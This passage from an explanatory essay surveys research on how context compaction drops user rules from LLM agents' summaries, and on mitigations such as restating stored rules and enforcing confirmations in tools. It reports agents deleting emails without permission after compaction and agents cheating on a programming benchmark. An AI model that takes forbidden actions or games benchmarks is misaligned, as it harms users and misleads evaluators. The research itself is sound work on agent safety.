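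*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar effect in an email task. The user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The instruction to wait was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction (8%).

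In their larger tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. This figure probably overstates the problem for good summarisers, because it includes two simple shortening methods that kept almost none, and because the researchers usually placed the instruction at the very start of a history of about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). One commercial model kept 98% in one setting but only 6.7% in another. Retention was also low when Wang and colleagues used requirements already present in programming tasks instead of inserting artificial instructions, with no method keeping more than 28.6%.

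*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports a much better result from 44 agent sessions. Their summaries preserved 81% of 269 user constraints according to one language-model judge, and about 75% according to another. In a separate programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Agents in that benchmark began cheating before the first summary, so lost rules can't explain why they started. These studies' results differ too much for a single retention rate to describe compaction in general.

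### Keeping the rules outside the summary

An engineer could avoid compaction by keeping the whole history, but agents also overlook rules in long histories. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that one model obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation and 33% at the sixteenth, while it always followed instructions to do something. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of tasks safely when a long history came with the relevant rule stated explicitly, but the rate fell by 12.4 percentage points when the model had to find the rule in the history. Compression can weaken safety even when it preserves a text's meaning. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) finds that models refuse less reliably when they receive a request in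 compressed numerical form.

A better solution is to store rules separately and add them to every summary. This resembles state augmentation, but it is easier than repairing a simulator's blind spot because the user has already stated the missing information. Chen's version adds about 47 tokens and didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

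Chen's method requires a rule that the system can quote. Wang and colleagues use a small language model to find such rules by reading only the user's messages. The model found at least 90% of the rules in each of three test settings. When models chose between an action that followed the rule and one that broke it, adding the stored rules raised the share of correct choices from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

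Restoring the rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it. In the email experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction immediately after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions. In one summary, the task had changed from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, which may have weakened the repeated instruction. For a rule this specific, an engineer could instead program the email tool to reject every deletion until the user confirms it, so the rule would hold whatever the summary left out.
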